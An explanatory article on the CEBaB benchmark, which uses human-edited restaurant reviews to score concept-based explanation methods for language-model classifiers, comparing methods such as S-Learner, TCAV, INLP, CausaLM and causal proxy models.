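# CEBaB: a benchmark for testing concept-based explanations of language models

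## What CEBaB measures and how its reviews were made

CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark) is a collection of short restaurant reviews for testing explanations of language models. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) presented it as the first large benchmark to pair natural text with deliberately edited versions of it. CEBaB tests explanations based on concepts, which are properties that a person can name and a text may express, such as a diner's opinion of the food. An explanation method estimates how a model's output would change if a concept changed. For example, if a classifier predicts two stars out of five for a review, the method might attribute the low rating to the diner's opinion of the food, and CEBaB can be used to test whether that is correct.

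A direct way to check whether the food affected the classifier's prediction is to change only the diner's opinion of the food and run the classifier again. If the prediction rises to four stars, the food mattered. This check requires the review that the same person would have written after the same evening with better food. That review is a counterfactual text, and nobody has it, because the diner ate one meal and wrote one review. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, by Feder, Keith and colleagues, illustrates it with forum posts that each carry either a male or a female icon. Nobody can observe how many likes the same post would have received with the other icon.

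Language models present the same problem as a forum, even though anyone who has a model can run it as often as they like. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) points out that neural networks are fully observed and deterministic, but the problem remains because the counterfactual inputs are missing.

### Confounded concepts

An easier substitute is to use existing reviews and subtract the average prediction for those that criticise the food from the average for those that praise it. But restaurants with good cooks tend to have good waiters too, so the difference also includes some of the effect of service. Suppose a classifier adds two stars for praise of the food and one for praise of the service, and 80% of the reviews that praise the food also praise the service, against 20% of those that criticise the food. The comparison then gives food an effect of 2 + (0.8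 − 0.2) × 1 = 2.6 stars, when the true effect is 2. If the classifier ignored food altogether, the comparison would still give food an effect of 0.6 stars. The restaurant's management is a confounder here because it influences both the concept under study (the food) and, through the service, the outcome.

Causal inference notation distinguishes observing a concept from setting it. If $f(x)$ is the model's output on text $x$, then $\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid C=c]$ is the average output over texts in which concept $C$ happens to have value $c$. $\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(C=c)]$ is the average output after intervening in the process that produces the texts to set $C$ to $c$, without changing the other concepts. The two are equal only when nothing confounds the concept.

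In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), Goyal, Feder and colleagues built a toy case in which confounding misleads an explanation method. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Then they flipped the colour of each test bar and compared the outputs. The predictions stayed the same, so the network had learned to ignore colour. TCAV, an explanation method that relies on correlations, nevertheless gave colour an importance of 1.0, though it had given zero when the colours were balanced. Goyal and colleagues coined the term causal concept effect (CaCE) for the quantity that recolouring reveals, which is the difference between the average outputs under $do(C=1)$ and $do(C=0)$. CEBaB adopts both the name and the idea.

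### What a network encodes and what it uses

Looking inside the model with a probe can't replace counterfactual texts, because a probe can show that a network contains information about a concept but not that the network uses it. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept off a network's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, prove the point with an example small enough to check by hand. Their network receives three whole numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. Three hidden units compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and the output weights on them are 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit and $k$ perfectly from the third, but overwriting both units with any values would leave the output unchanged, because only the middle unit affects the output.

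That network is contrived, but trained networks behave in much the same way. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. For one architecture, a probe still recovered the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.9% for models trained on the same amount of unrestricted data. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with and had little to do with the task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from the hidden states of the language model BERT and measured how its word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the predictions.

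Newer experiments also suggest that a concept a probe can read from a model may have little effect on the model's output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that small networks trained on nested brackets encode the nesting depth in a form that a probe can read, but that deleting the directions the probe relies on hardly changes the networks' behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a probe for whether a statement is true. They split the model's hidden states into separate features and ranked these twice, by weight in the probe and by influence on the output. The rankings overlapped by about 12%. Switching off features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, against 6% for features that ranked high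 only in the probe and 1% for random ones. A probe can therefore suggest which concepts a model might use, but showing that the model uses one requires changing something and observing the effect on the output. CEBaB makes this change in the text itself.

### From synthetic texts to real ones

Some earlier tests had done this with artificial texts. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) made one kind by deleting every adjective from product and film reviews, so that "a lovely table" became "a table". They made another kind, for gender and race, by generating 33,738 sentences from 42 templates and swapping the names and pronouns, for example changing Sara to Dan in a sentence about feeling excited on the way to the gym. Swapping names in a template gives an exact counterfactual, but the sentences are stilted. Deleting adjectives uses real reviews, but it can break the grammar, and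 the adjectives only partly express the more abstract concept that the deletion is meant to remove. They had no counterfactual texts for a third kind of concept, the topic of a review, because changing the topic would mean rewriting the whole review.

They had considered asking people to do the rewriting but rejected the idea as too slow and costly for large datasets. Two of them, Amir Feder and Roi Reichart, later co-wrote CEBaB, for which people did the rewriting.

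The design is based on a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. The graph starts with the state of the world, $U$, which is one person's visit to one restaurant and everything about it that bears on the review. $U$ influences four concepts, the reviewer's views of food, service, ambiance and noise, each of which is positive, negative or unknown. "Unknown" means that the review does not express a view, so the concepts record what the reviewer wrote, which may leave out things the reviewer noticed. The concepts then influence the text $X$. $U$ also influences the text directly, through everything outside the four concepts, such as the choice of dish and the writer's style. Finally, the model being explained turns the text into a list of scores, one for each star rating. Only this last step can be inspected. Because all four concepts depend on $U$, they tend to move together across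 reviews, which is the confounding problem again. Isolating the effect of one concept requires keeping $U$ fixed and changing only that concept.

### How workers edited the reviews

Crowdworkers wrote and labelled the texts in three rounds. In the first, a worker received a real review from the booking site OpenTable and a goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative or hiding any opinion of it, and rewrote the review to meet the goal while leaving the rest as it was. In the second, five workers labelled every text for each concept as positive, negative or "can't tell". In the third, five workers gave every text a star rating. A label or rating counts if at least three of the five workers agree on it. The project began with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants and ended with 15,089 texts. The original reviews lean negative, and 1,207 of them had two stars on OpenTable.

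One original review complains of flavourless, rubbery pasta, a husband's cold plate and a 45-minute wait. The worker who had to make the food positive changed the pasta to an amazing dish, dropped the cold plate and kept the wait. The majority rating rose from one star to three. Two texts like these, which come from the same original review and differ in the label of only one concept, form an edit pair. The benchmark scores explanations on these pairs. It has 3,505 for food and 1,613 for noise, which reviewers mention less often.

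The editing went very well, judging by the workers' own labels. In 99% of cases the majority label for the edited concept matched the goal, and 88% of the texts have a majority star rating. But the 99% figure covers only the concept that the worker set out to change. The labels for the other three concepts help detect side effects on those concepts, but there is no check for changes outside the four. In one edit pair from a random sample, both texts are a single sentence about an afternoon at a place called Shorebreak. The writers hated their afternoon when the goal was negative ambiance and loved it when the goal was to hide the ambiance. The ambiance label changed from negative to unknown, while the rating rose from one star to five. It is hard to believe that the change in ambiance alone caused that rise. Researchers later disagreed about whether human edits are a sound standard at all.

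A second worry is that the edits depend partly on chance, since two people with the same review and the same goal will write different things, and the benchmark normally has only one of their edits. As a check, the dataset includes 176 cases in which two edits share both the original and the goal. In most of these, the majority ratings differ by at most one star. This is reassuring for averages over hundreds of pairs, but one star is a large difference for a single pair, because changing a review's opinion of noise from negative to positive moves the rating by less than that on average.

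Each original review and all its edits go into the same set, whether training, development or test, so no model is tested on a review after seeing another version of it in training. If any text in such a group lacks a majority rating, the whole group goes into the training set. This keeps ambiguous cases out of the test set, and probably makes its reviews a little clearer than reviews in general. Individual workers do appear in more than one set. A classifier correctly identified which of the five busiest workers had written a text 27% of the time, against 16% for guessing, so workers' personal styles are only slightly detectable.

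The training set has an inclusive version with all 11,728 texts and an exclusive version with 1,755, one from each family. A model trained on both a review and its edits could learn the effect of each concept directly from the contrast, an advantage that no ordinary classifier has. Abraham and colleagues therefore trained the classifiers they wanted to explain on the exclusive version.

### Scoring an explanation

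Let $x$ be the review from visit $u$, with concept $C$ at value $c$. The individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE, of changing $C$ to $c'$ is

$$\mathrm{ICaCE}(x, c') = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C=c',\, U=u)\big] - f(x).$$

The first term averages over all the reviews that the same visit could have produced with the concept at $c'$. Since nobody can compute that average, CEBaB puts the one edited text, $x'$, in its place:

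$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}(x, x') = f(x') - f(x).$$

The hat marks an estimate from data. This is simply the explained model's scores after the edit minus its scores before. Averaging over the set $D_C^{c \to c'}$ of all edit pairs that make the same change gives the estimate of the causal concept effect:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CaCE}}(C, c, c') = \frac{1}{|D_C^{c \to c'}|} \sum_{(x, x') \in D_C^{c \to c'}} \widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}(x, x').$$

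An explanation method $\mathcal{E}$ receives the original text and the desired change and predicts the effect. Its score, the ICaCE-Error, is the average distance between prediction and observation over all edit pairs $D$, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{ICaCE\text{-}Error}(\mathcal{E}) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x, x') \in D} \mathrm{Dist}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}(x, x'),\ \mathcal{E}(x, c')\big).$$

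Abraham and colleagues compute the distance for each pair before averaging, because they take the practical question to be why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. This is also a stricter test than comparing average effects. If better service raises the prediction for one review and lowers it for another, a method that predicts no effect for either could match the average exactly and be wrong about both. However, the score also depends on how each worker happened to word the edit. Even a method that gave the true ICaCE exactly would usually miss the effect of the particular edit, so a score of zero is not a realistic target.

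CEBaB uses three distances to compare an observed effect $a$ with a predicted effect $b$, because each effect is a list of numbers with both a direction and a size. The cosine distance $1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$ compares only direction, and the norm difference $\big|\,\|a\| - \|b\|\,\big|$ compares only size. The L2 distance $\|a - b\|$, the ordinary straight-line distance, depends on both.

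An invented example with three classes (negative, neutral, positive) shows how the three metrics behave. A classifier gives a review the scores (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). A worker edits the review to make the food bad, and the scores become (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The observed effect is the difference, (0.5, 0.1, −0.6). An explanation method predicted (0.3, 0.1, −0.4). The cosine distance is about 0.004, close to zero, because the method correctly predicted that probability would move from positive to negative. The norm difference is 0.28, because the observed effect has length 0.79 and the predicted one 0.51. The L2 distance is also 0.28, almost entirely because the predicted effect is too small. A second method predicts the exact opposite of the observed effect, (−0.5, −0.1, 0.6). Its cosine distance is 2, the worst possible, and its L2 distance is 1.57. Its norm difference is still zero, a perfect score,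 so the norm difference is misleading when read alone.

### Effects on people and effects on the model

CEBaB contains star ratings from people and predictions from models, so one can calculate the effect of an edit on either. For people, the effect is the change in the majority rating between the two texts of an edit pair. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 Google language model that is tiny by current standards, to predict the star ratings, then compared the average effects for BERT with those for people. They used only BERT's most probable rating for each text, so both sets of averages are in stars.

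| Concept | People, negative to positive | BERT, negative to positive | People, negative to unknown | BERT, negative to unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

When an opinion changes from negative to positive, the concepts rank in the same order by their effect on BERT's predictions and on people's ratings. For food and noise, the effect on BERT nearly matches the effect on people. The figures for people pool the training, development and test sets, so small gaps may only reflect a different mix of reviews. For service, however, changing the opinion from bad to good moves BERT's prediction by 1.42 stars, almost 50% more than it moves people's ratings of the same kind of text, and BERT's figure varied by only about 0.04 across five training runs.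 Removing a complaint about the food changes BERT's prediction less than it changes people's ratings.

ICaCE-Error scores an explanation method against the effects measured in the model, even where these differ from the effects measured in human ratings. A method that estimated the effect of service at 0.98 stars would be right about the human raters but wrong about BERT. Anyone using it to check whether BERT gives too much weight to a rude waiter would wrongly conclude that it does not.

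## The explanation methods compared and how they scored

Abraham and colleagues used CEBaB to compare six published explanation methods with their own simple baseline, Approx. Some of the methods receive the concept's new value along with the review, and some need access to the classifier's internals. None of them learned from pairs of original and edited reviews. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* notes that this was normal at the time.

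### Comparing outputs across reviews

Approx is a crude form of matching. It replaces the missing counterfactual text with a similar, real review by someone else. Suppose a review $x$ praises both the food and the service, and we want to predict the effect of making the food bad. Approx randomly picks an original review $\tilde{x}$ that criticises the food, praises the service and has the same labels for ambiance and noise. The predicted effect is $f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$. Even with the right labels, the two reviews may concern different restaurants, and one writer may be much angrier than the other.

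CONEXP (conditional expectation), a baseline from Goyal and colleagues, subtracts one group average from another:

$$\mathrm{CONEXP}(C, c, c') = \frac{1}{|D^{C=c'}|}\sum_{x \in D^{C=c'}} f(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^{C=c}|}\sum_{x \in D^{C=c}} f(x).$$

Here $D^{C=c}$ is the set of reviews in which concept $C$ has value $c$. In the earlier example, this comparison gave food an effect of 2.6 stars instead of 2. It also predicts the same effect for every review.

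S-Learner trains a logistic regression $g$ to predict the classifier's output from the four concept labels, without the text. To estimate an effect, one changes a single label and subtracts the old prediction of $g$ from the new one. Because service has its own weights in the regression, the effect of good service need not be attributed to food. The method comes from statistics, and *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) describes it as predicting the outcome from all the features, with no special role for the treatment. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) points out that the fitted model can therefore leave out the treatment. This seems a small risk with only four concepts as inputs, but S-Learner does miss everything that the labels leave out, such as the difference between bland soup and food poisoning,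 which are both labeled "negative food".

Approx and S-Learner need labels for all four concepts, which new reviews lack, so Abraham and colleagues used additional classifiers to predict them. On the test reviews, similar classifiers reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) between 0.82 and 0.88, so the labels both methods use are sometimes wrong.

### Using a concept's direction inside the network

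TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) looks for a direction in the network's hidden states that corresponds to a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed it for image classifiers. To find out whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras, they collected striped images and random images, ran both through the network and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of hidden states apart. The direction $v_C$ perpendicular to the boundary stands for "more striped". If $z_k$ is the network's raw score for class $k$ and $h$ the hidden state, the sensitivity of the class to the concept is

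$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla z_k(h) \cdot v_C,$$

which is the rate at which the score rises when the hidden state moves slightly in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this number is positive. Random images also yield a direction of some kind, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times and kept only concepts whose scores differed consistently from one half.

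CEBaB requires a predicted change for each review, so Abraham and colleagues used the sensitivities themselves instead of a share of images, a variant that Kim and colleagues had mentioned. They mapped the sensitivities to the range from −1 to 1 to make them comparable with differences in probability. They trained the linear classifier to separate reviews that express any opinion of the concept, good or bad, from reviews that express none. The food direction therefore represents whether a review discusses the food, not whether the food was good.

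ConceptSHAP divides credit among a set of concepts. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, started from a "completeness" score $\eta$, which measures how much of a network's accuracy survives when the network has only the concepts to go on. A score of 1 means that the concepts suffice, and 0 means that the network does no better than guessing. For a classifier of film reviews, four automatically discovered concepts reached 0.97. Each concept's part in this total is its Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff among $m$ players:

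$$s_C = \sum_{S \subseteq \{C_1,\dots,C_m\} \setminus \{C\}} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{C\}) - \eta(S)\big].$$

The formula averages how much a concept adds to $\eta$ over all the orders in which the concepts could be included. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.2 with neither food nor service, 0.5 with food alone, 0.3 with service alone and 0.7 with both. Food adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is 0.35. Service gets 0.15, and the two shares add up to the whole rise of 0.5. For CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues defined $\eta$ as the classifier's probabilities for one review instead of an accuracy. They also used TCAV's directions for the four labelled concepts instead of letting the method discover its own.

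### Removing a concept

The remaining two methods remove a concept from the hidden states and measure how the output changes. One is INLP (iterative nullspace projection), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues describe in *Null It Out* (2020). They train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the hidden states, then remove the component of each state that lies along the classifier's direction. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, each state $h$ becomes $h - (h \cdot w)\,w$. Another linear classifier can usually still predict the concept using a different direction, so they repeat the two steps until no linear classifier succeeds.

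INLP was designed to remove bias, for example gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0% accuracy, because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find. This may matter for CEBaB, where the classifiers being explained have a nonlinear final stage that could use what remains.

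INLP may also remove too much. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed other relations between words less. Abraham and colleagues ran ten rounds, although their linear classifiers had fallen to chance after four or five. INLP's estimate of a concept's effect also includes the effect of any damage to unrelated information.

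CausaLM retrains the language model so that it no longer encodes the concept. Feder and colleagues take a copy of BERT and continue its ordinary language training with two extra tasks, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

$$L = L_{\text{language}} + L_{\text{control}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{concept}}.$$

$L_{\text{concept}}$ is the error of a small classifier that predicts the concept from the hidden states. The minus sign trains BERT to increase this error, while the classifier is trained to reduce it. $L_{\text{control}}$ is the error in predicting a second concept, a likely confounder, and its plus sign trains BERT to keep that information. On CEBaB, this control is the concept most correlated with the one under study. A new classifier on top of the altered BERT then gives the output "without" the concept, and the method subtracts the original output from it.

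In Feder and colleagues' own tests, CausaLM's estimates were much closer to the true effects than INLP's. In one dataset of template sentences, changing a person's gender changed a mood classifier's probabilities by 0.086 on average. CausaLM estimated 0.125 and INLP 0.313. For race, the true figure was 0.014, while CausaLM estimated 0.046 and INLP 0.591. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overestimates effects because it does nothing to preserve the control concept. Their tests measured the average size of an effect but not its direction, because they added up absolute changes in probability.

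### What each method has to work with

| Method | Access to the classifier | Receives the new value? | Changes it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | Outputs only | Yes | Any |
| CONEXP | Outputs only | Yes | Any |
| S-Learner | Outputs only | Yes | Any |
| TCAV | Weights | No | One answer per review and concept |
| ConceptSHAP | Weights | No | One answer per review and concept |
| INLP | Weights | No | Removal only |
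| CausaLM | Training procedure | No | Removal only |

Abraham and colleagues count only S-Learner and CausaLM as controlling for confounders. Approx arguably controls for them too, because it matches on the other three concepts as well as the one that changes.

### The scores for BERT

The main experiment tests explanations of a BERT model that predicts ratings from one to five stars, and averages the scores over five training runs. Lower scores are better throughout. The random row shows the scores of a baseline that returns the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

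| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | **0.44** |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | **0.74** | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.80 | **0.59** | 0.73 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that most methods "cannot beat a simple baseline", which is right in the sense that no method beats Approx on all three distances. But Approx is clearly best only on the size of effects. S-Learner has the lowest L2 distance. On direction, S-Learner is close behind INLP and Approx, which are effectively tied because INLP's score varied by 0.03 between training runs.

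TCAV and ConceptSHAP do no better than random guessing on direction. TCAV, INLP and CausaLM do no better than random guessing on size, and ConceptSHAP does far worse than random guessing on L2.

Approx probably does well on size because it subtracts one real output from another, which is also how the true effect is calculated. When a classifier goes from confidently predicting two stars to confidently predicting five, the difference is a long vector. CONEXP averages over many reviews and S-Learner smooths over them, so both tend to predict shorter vectors. Predicting long vectors hurts Approx on L2, because a long vector in the wrong direction adds more error than a short one.

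An L2 distance of 0.81 may be no better than always predicting no effect. TCAV's L2 distance is only slightly larger than its norm difference, which suggests that its vectors were very short. If so, its L2 distance roughly equals the average length of the true effects, and a method that always returned zeros would also score about 0.8. Abraham and colleagues did not include such a baseline. S-Learner would be the only method to clearly beat it on L2, and only by a modest amount.

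### Other classifiers and coarser ratings

Abraham and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other pretrained language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and with an LSTM, an older kind of network. Like BERT, all are small. The results for RoBERTa are nearly the same as for BERT. For GPT-2, S-Learner matches or beats the baseline, Approx, on all three measures, scoring 0.60 on L2, 0.59 on cosine and 0.40 on size, against 0.72, 0.59 and 0.41 for Approx. INLP no longer estimates direction well for GPT-2, where its cosine distance is 1.00.

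The main result reverses for the LSTM on L2. Approx scores 0.86, and every published method except ConceptSHAP beats it. CausaLM comes second with 0.76, but its norm difference is also 0.76 and its cosine distance is 1.00, the same values that predicting zero would produce. Apparently a method can beat Approx here by predicting effects close to zero.

The baseline, Approx, is much stronger with two-way ratings. Abraham and colleagues merged one and two stars into "negative" and four and five into "positive", and dropped the three-star reviews. For BERT, Approx has an L2 distance of 0.19, against 0.31 for S-Learner and TCAV and 0.51 for CONEXP and INLP. Approx scores nearly the same for the other three classifiers.

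Approx's cosine distance for BERT, however, rises to 0.75, which is worse than CONEXP's 0.64. With two classes, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, so a predicted effect points in either exactly the right direction, for a distance of 0, or exactly the wrong one, for a distance of 2. An average of 0.75 means that Approx gets the direction wrong for about three pairs in eight. In these pairs, the observed or predicted effect must be tiny, because Approx's L2 distance and norm difference are equal to two decimals, and they would differ if both effects were large and pointed in opposite directions. Cosine distance gives a negligible effect the same weight as a large one, so for two-way ratings it is a poor measure of how useful a method is.

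Across all these settings, the baseline is less dominant than the headline result suggests, and S-Learner at least matches it for five-star ratings. This gives little support to the more elaborate methods, since S-Learner is itself only a logistic regression on four labels. These two simple methods, which don't use the classifier's internals, generally did better than the four that do. The main exception was INLP's performance in estimating the direction of effects on BERT and RoBERTa.

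### Unequal information

The methods had access to different information, though. Approx and S-Learner use the new value of the concept and predicted labels for all four concepts. CONEXP uses the old and new values. The other four methods use none of this information, and Abraham and colleagues give this as the reason that Approx and S-Learner outperform most of them.

The missing information could by itself explain TCAV's cosine distance of 1.00, which Abraham and colleagues leave open. TCAV does not know whether the food is about to improve or get worse. Suppose it returns the same vector $b$ in both cases, while the true effect is $a$ one way and $-a$ the other. If $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $b$, the average cosine distance is

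$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - \cos\theta) + (1 + \cos\theta)\big] = 1,$$

whatever $b$ is. So if the benchmark scores each edit pair in both directions, a method of this kind cannot do much better than chance, however well it has located the concept. This is a conjecture, and an approximate one, since TCAV's vector also depends on the text and the two texts of a pair differ. But its direction for "discusses the food" would in any case be a poor guide to whether a change of opinion is good or bad.

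ConceptSHAP's score of 1.11 may have a similar cause. A Shapley share measures what a concept adds to the output, but hiding or reversing an opinion removes that contribution, so the share would tend to have the wrong sign. Flipping every sign would change the score to 0.89, which is better than random but still poor.

Removal methods can avoid the problem even though they don't receive the new value, because the effect of removing an opinion depends on what the opinion was. Removing praise lowers the predicted rating, and removing a complaint raises it. This gives the right direction for a change from good to bad or from bad to good, but the wrong size. Removing a complaint about the food moves BERT's prediction only about half as far as turning it into praise, so even a perfect removal method would greatly underestimate the effect of changing the complaint to praise. If a review doesn't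 mention the food, there is nothing to remove. In the whole dataset, only about 30% of the possible changes between the two texts of an edit pair end in "unknown", the one case that INLP and CausaLM can estimate properly. INLP's 1.00 on GPT-2 and CausaLM's 1.00 on the LSTM also show that removal methods don't always have an advantage on direction.

INLP's result on BERT is therefore more impressive than its rank suggests. Abraham and colleagues propose that it does well because, like Approx, it uses the original classifier directly, whereas CausaLM trains a new model. This explanation fits the BERT scores, but S-Learner also replaces the classifier with a new model and has the lowest L2 distance of all. Abraham and colleagues suggest extending INLP to use the old and new values too, which would make the test fairer.

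### Methods outside their original use

Defenders of TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM could also object that CEBaB tested altered versions of them. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to test whether a concept matters to a whole class, and Yeh and colleagues designed ConceptSHAP to find which concepts account for a network's accuracy. Neither group claimed that its method could predict how one output would change after one edit. Abraham and colleagues answer that researchers already used all these methods to explain models by estimating effects, which seems a good reason to test them that way. The results are strong evidence against reading a TCAV sensitivity as the amount by which better food would raise a rating.

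The low scores apply only to the task CEBaB set, and the methods' original uses need separate tests. Goyal and colleagues showed with coloured bars that TCAV's share of sensitive examples has its own problem with confounding, but CEBaB did not measure it. The benchmark also does not test whether ConceptSHAP divides accuracy sensibly among concepts it has discovered itself, or whether INLP makes a classifier fairer. CausaLM's original use is closer to CEBaB's task. Feder and colleagues built it to estimate average effects, and Abraham and colleagues adapted it by leaving out the averaging. Errors on single reviews can cancel in an average, so CausaLM could estimate average effects well even if it estimates effects on single reviews poorly. CEBaB's edit pairs could be used to test this, but Abraham and colleagues did not do so.

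## Causal proxy models and interventions on hidden states

The first methods tested on CEBaB had to predict the effect of an edit without having seen any edits. Zhengxuan Wu, Karel D'Oosterlinck and three colleagues dropped this restriction in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*. The five researchers, four of whom had also worked on CEBaB, trained a second model, the proxy, to copy the explained model's output on real reviews and to predict the output the explained model would give if one concept changed. Once trained, the proxy can estimate effects for new reviews that nobody has edited.

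### How a proxy learns

The proxy $P$ starts as an exact copy of the explained model $N$, and only the proxy changes during training. The first part of the loss keeps the two alike on ordinary reviews:

$$L_{\text{mimic}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(N(x),\, P(x)\big).$$

CE is a smoothed cross-entropy, which is lowest when both models give the same scores. The smoothing gives more weight to unlikely ratings, so the proxy must match all the scores, not only the highest.

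The second part of the loss uses pairs of texts, a review $x$ and a stand-in $\tilde{x}$ for its counterfactual. The stand-in is either a crowdworker's edit or, as in Approx, a real review by someone else that has the desired labels. In an invented example, the explained model predicts three stars for "The pasta was delicious, but our waiter ignored us". A worker edits the review to say the pasta was tasteless, and the prediction falls to one star. The proxy must learn to produce the one-star output from only the original review and a signal that the food is now bad. The method's two variants use different signals.

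In the input variant, the signal is an extra token, an artificial word at the end of the review. Each combination of concept and new value has its own token, which starts as random numbers. The loss is

$$L_{\text{input}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(N(\tilde{x}),\, P(x;\, t_{C \leftarrow c'})\big).$$

The proxy's input is the pasta review followed by the token for "food becomes negative", and training moves its output towards one star. After training on thousands of such pairs, adding the token shifts the proxy's output as if the food in the review had become negative. To explain a new review, one appends the token, runs the proxy and subtracts the explained model's output on the unchanged review from the proxy's output.

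The hidden-state variant uses no token. The team instead assigns each concept a slot in the proxy's hidden state. For BERT they use the state at the first position in the tenth of twelve layers, which has 768 numbers, and give each concept 192 of them. They then run the proxy on a second review, the source, which only has to criticise the food. Suppose it is "Cold soup, lovely terrace". They copy the food slot from this run into the run on the pasta review and let the remaining layers finish. This swap is an interchange intervention, and the loss compares its result with the same one-star target:

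$$L_{\text{hidden}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(N(\tilde{x}),\, P_{H^C \leftarrow H^C_s}(x)\big).$$

Here $H^C$ is the slot for concept $C$, and $H^C_s$ is its content on the source $s$. The information that the food has become bad reaches the proxy only through those 192 numbers, so training pushes the proxy to store what matters about food there. Training also pushes it to keep other concepts out of the slot. If the food slot also encoded the source's lovely terrace, the swap would add praise of the ambiance to a review that has none, and the predicted rating would be too high. A further loss trains a small classifier to predict each concept's label from its slot.

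To explain a new review, one takes the food slot from any training review with the desired label and again subtracts the explained model's output. The label is essential, since picking source reviews at random raised the L2 distance for RoBERTa from 0.47 to 0.72.

### What the extra texts contribute

The team trained proxies for the four classifiers from the original CEBaB comparison. They got 19,684 training pairs from human edits and 74,574 by matching real reviews on their labels. The table shows L2 distances on the test set. S-Learner, trained without counterfactual texts, had the best score of the earlier methods for every classifier.

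| Explained model | S-Learner | GPT-3, matched | Input proxy, matched | Hidden-state proxy, matched | GPT-3, edits | Input proxy, edits | Hidden-state proxy, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 | **0.60** | **0.45** | **0.45** | **0.45** |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.74 | **0.66** | 0.67 | 0.48 | **0.46** | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | **0.51** | 0.43 | **0.41** | **0.41** |
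| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.66 | **0.64** | **0.49** | 0.52 | 0.54 |

For BERT, S-Learner was probably only slightly better than always predicting no effect, while a proxy trained on edits removes nearly half of the error. The proxies also predict the direction of effects better. The best earlier cosine distance for BERT was 0.59, and the input proxy lowers it to 0.46 when trained on matched reviews and 0.35 when trained on edits. Both variants beat the best earlier result by a large margin in all settings but one, although the team claims this for every setting. The exception is the size of effects on RoBERTa, where the hidden-state proxy trained on matched reviews only ties with Approx at 0.45.

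But the proxies trained on human edits that the earlier methods never had. Those edits came from the same project as the test edits, and the workers had the same instructions. A proxy can therefore learn how CEBaB's workers tend to rewrite reviews, which lowers its error but would be of little use elsewhere. The scores for proxies trained on matched reviews are a fairer comparison, because Approx and S-Learner rely on the same kind of labels. With matched reviews, the L2 distance for BERT falls from 0.74 to 0.63 or 0.60, about half the improvement from training on human edits, or less. Even these proxies got some help from human edits, since the team used the development set's edit pairs to decide when to stop training.

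More data alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When the team added the human edits to S-Learner's training data, its L2 distance for BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. They attribute the gain to training on the counterfactual outputs. This is probably right, but S-Learner is a weak test because a regression on four labels can gain very little from extra texts. The proxies also have the advantage of subtracting the explained model's real output.

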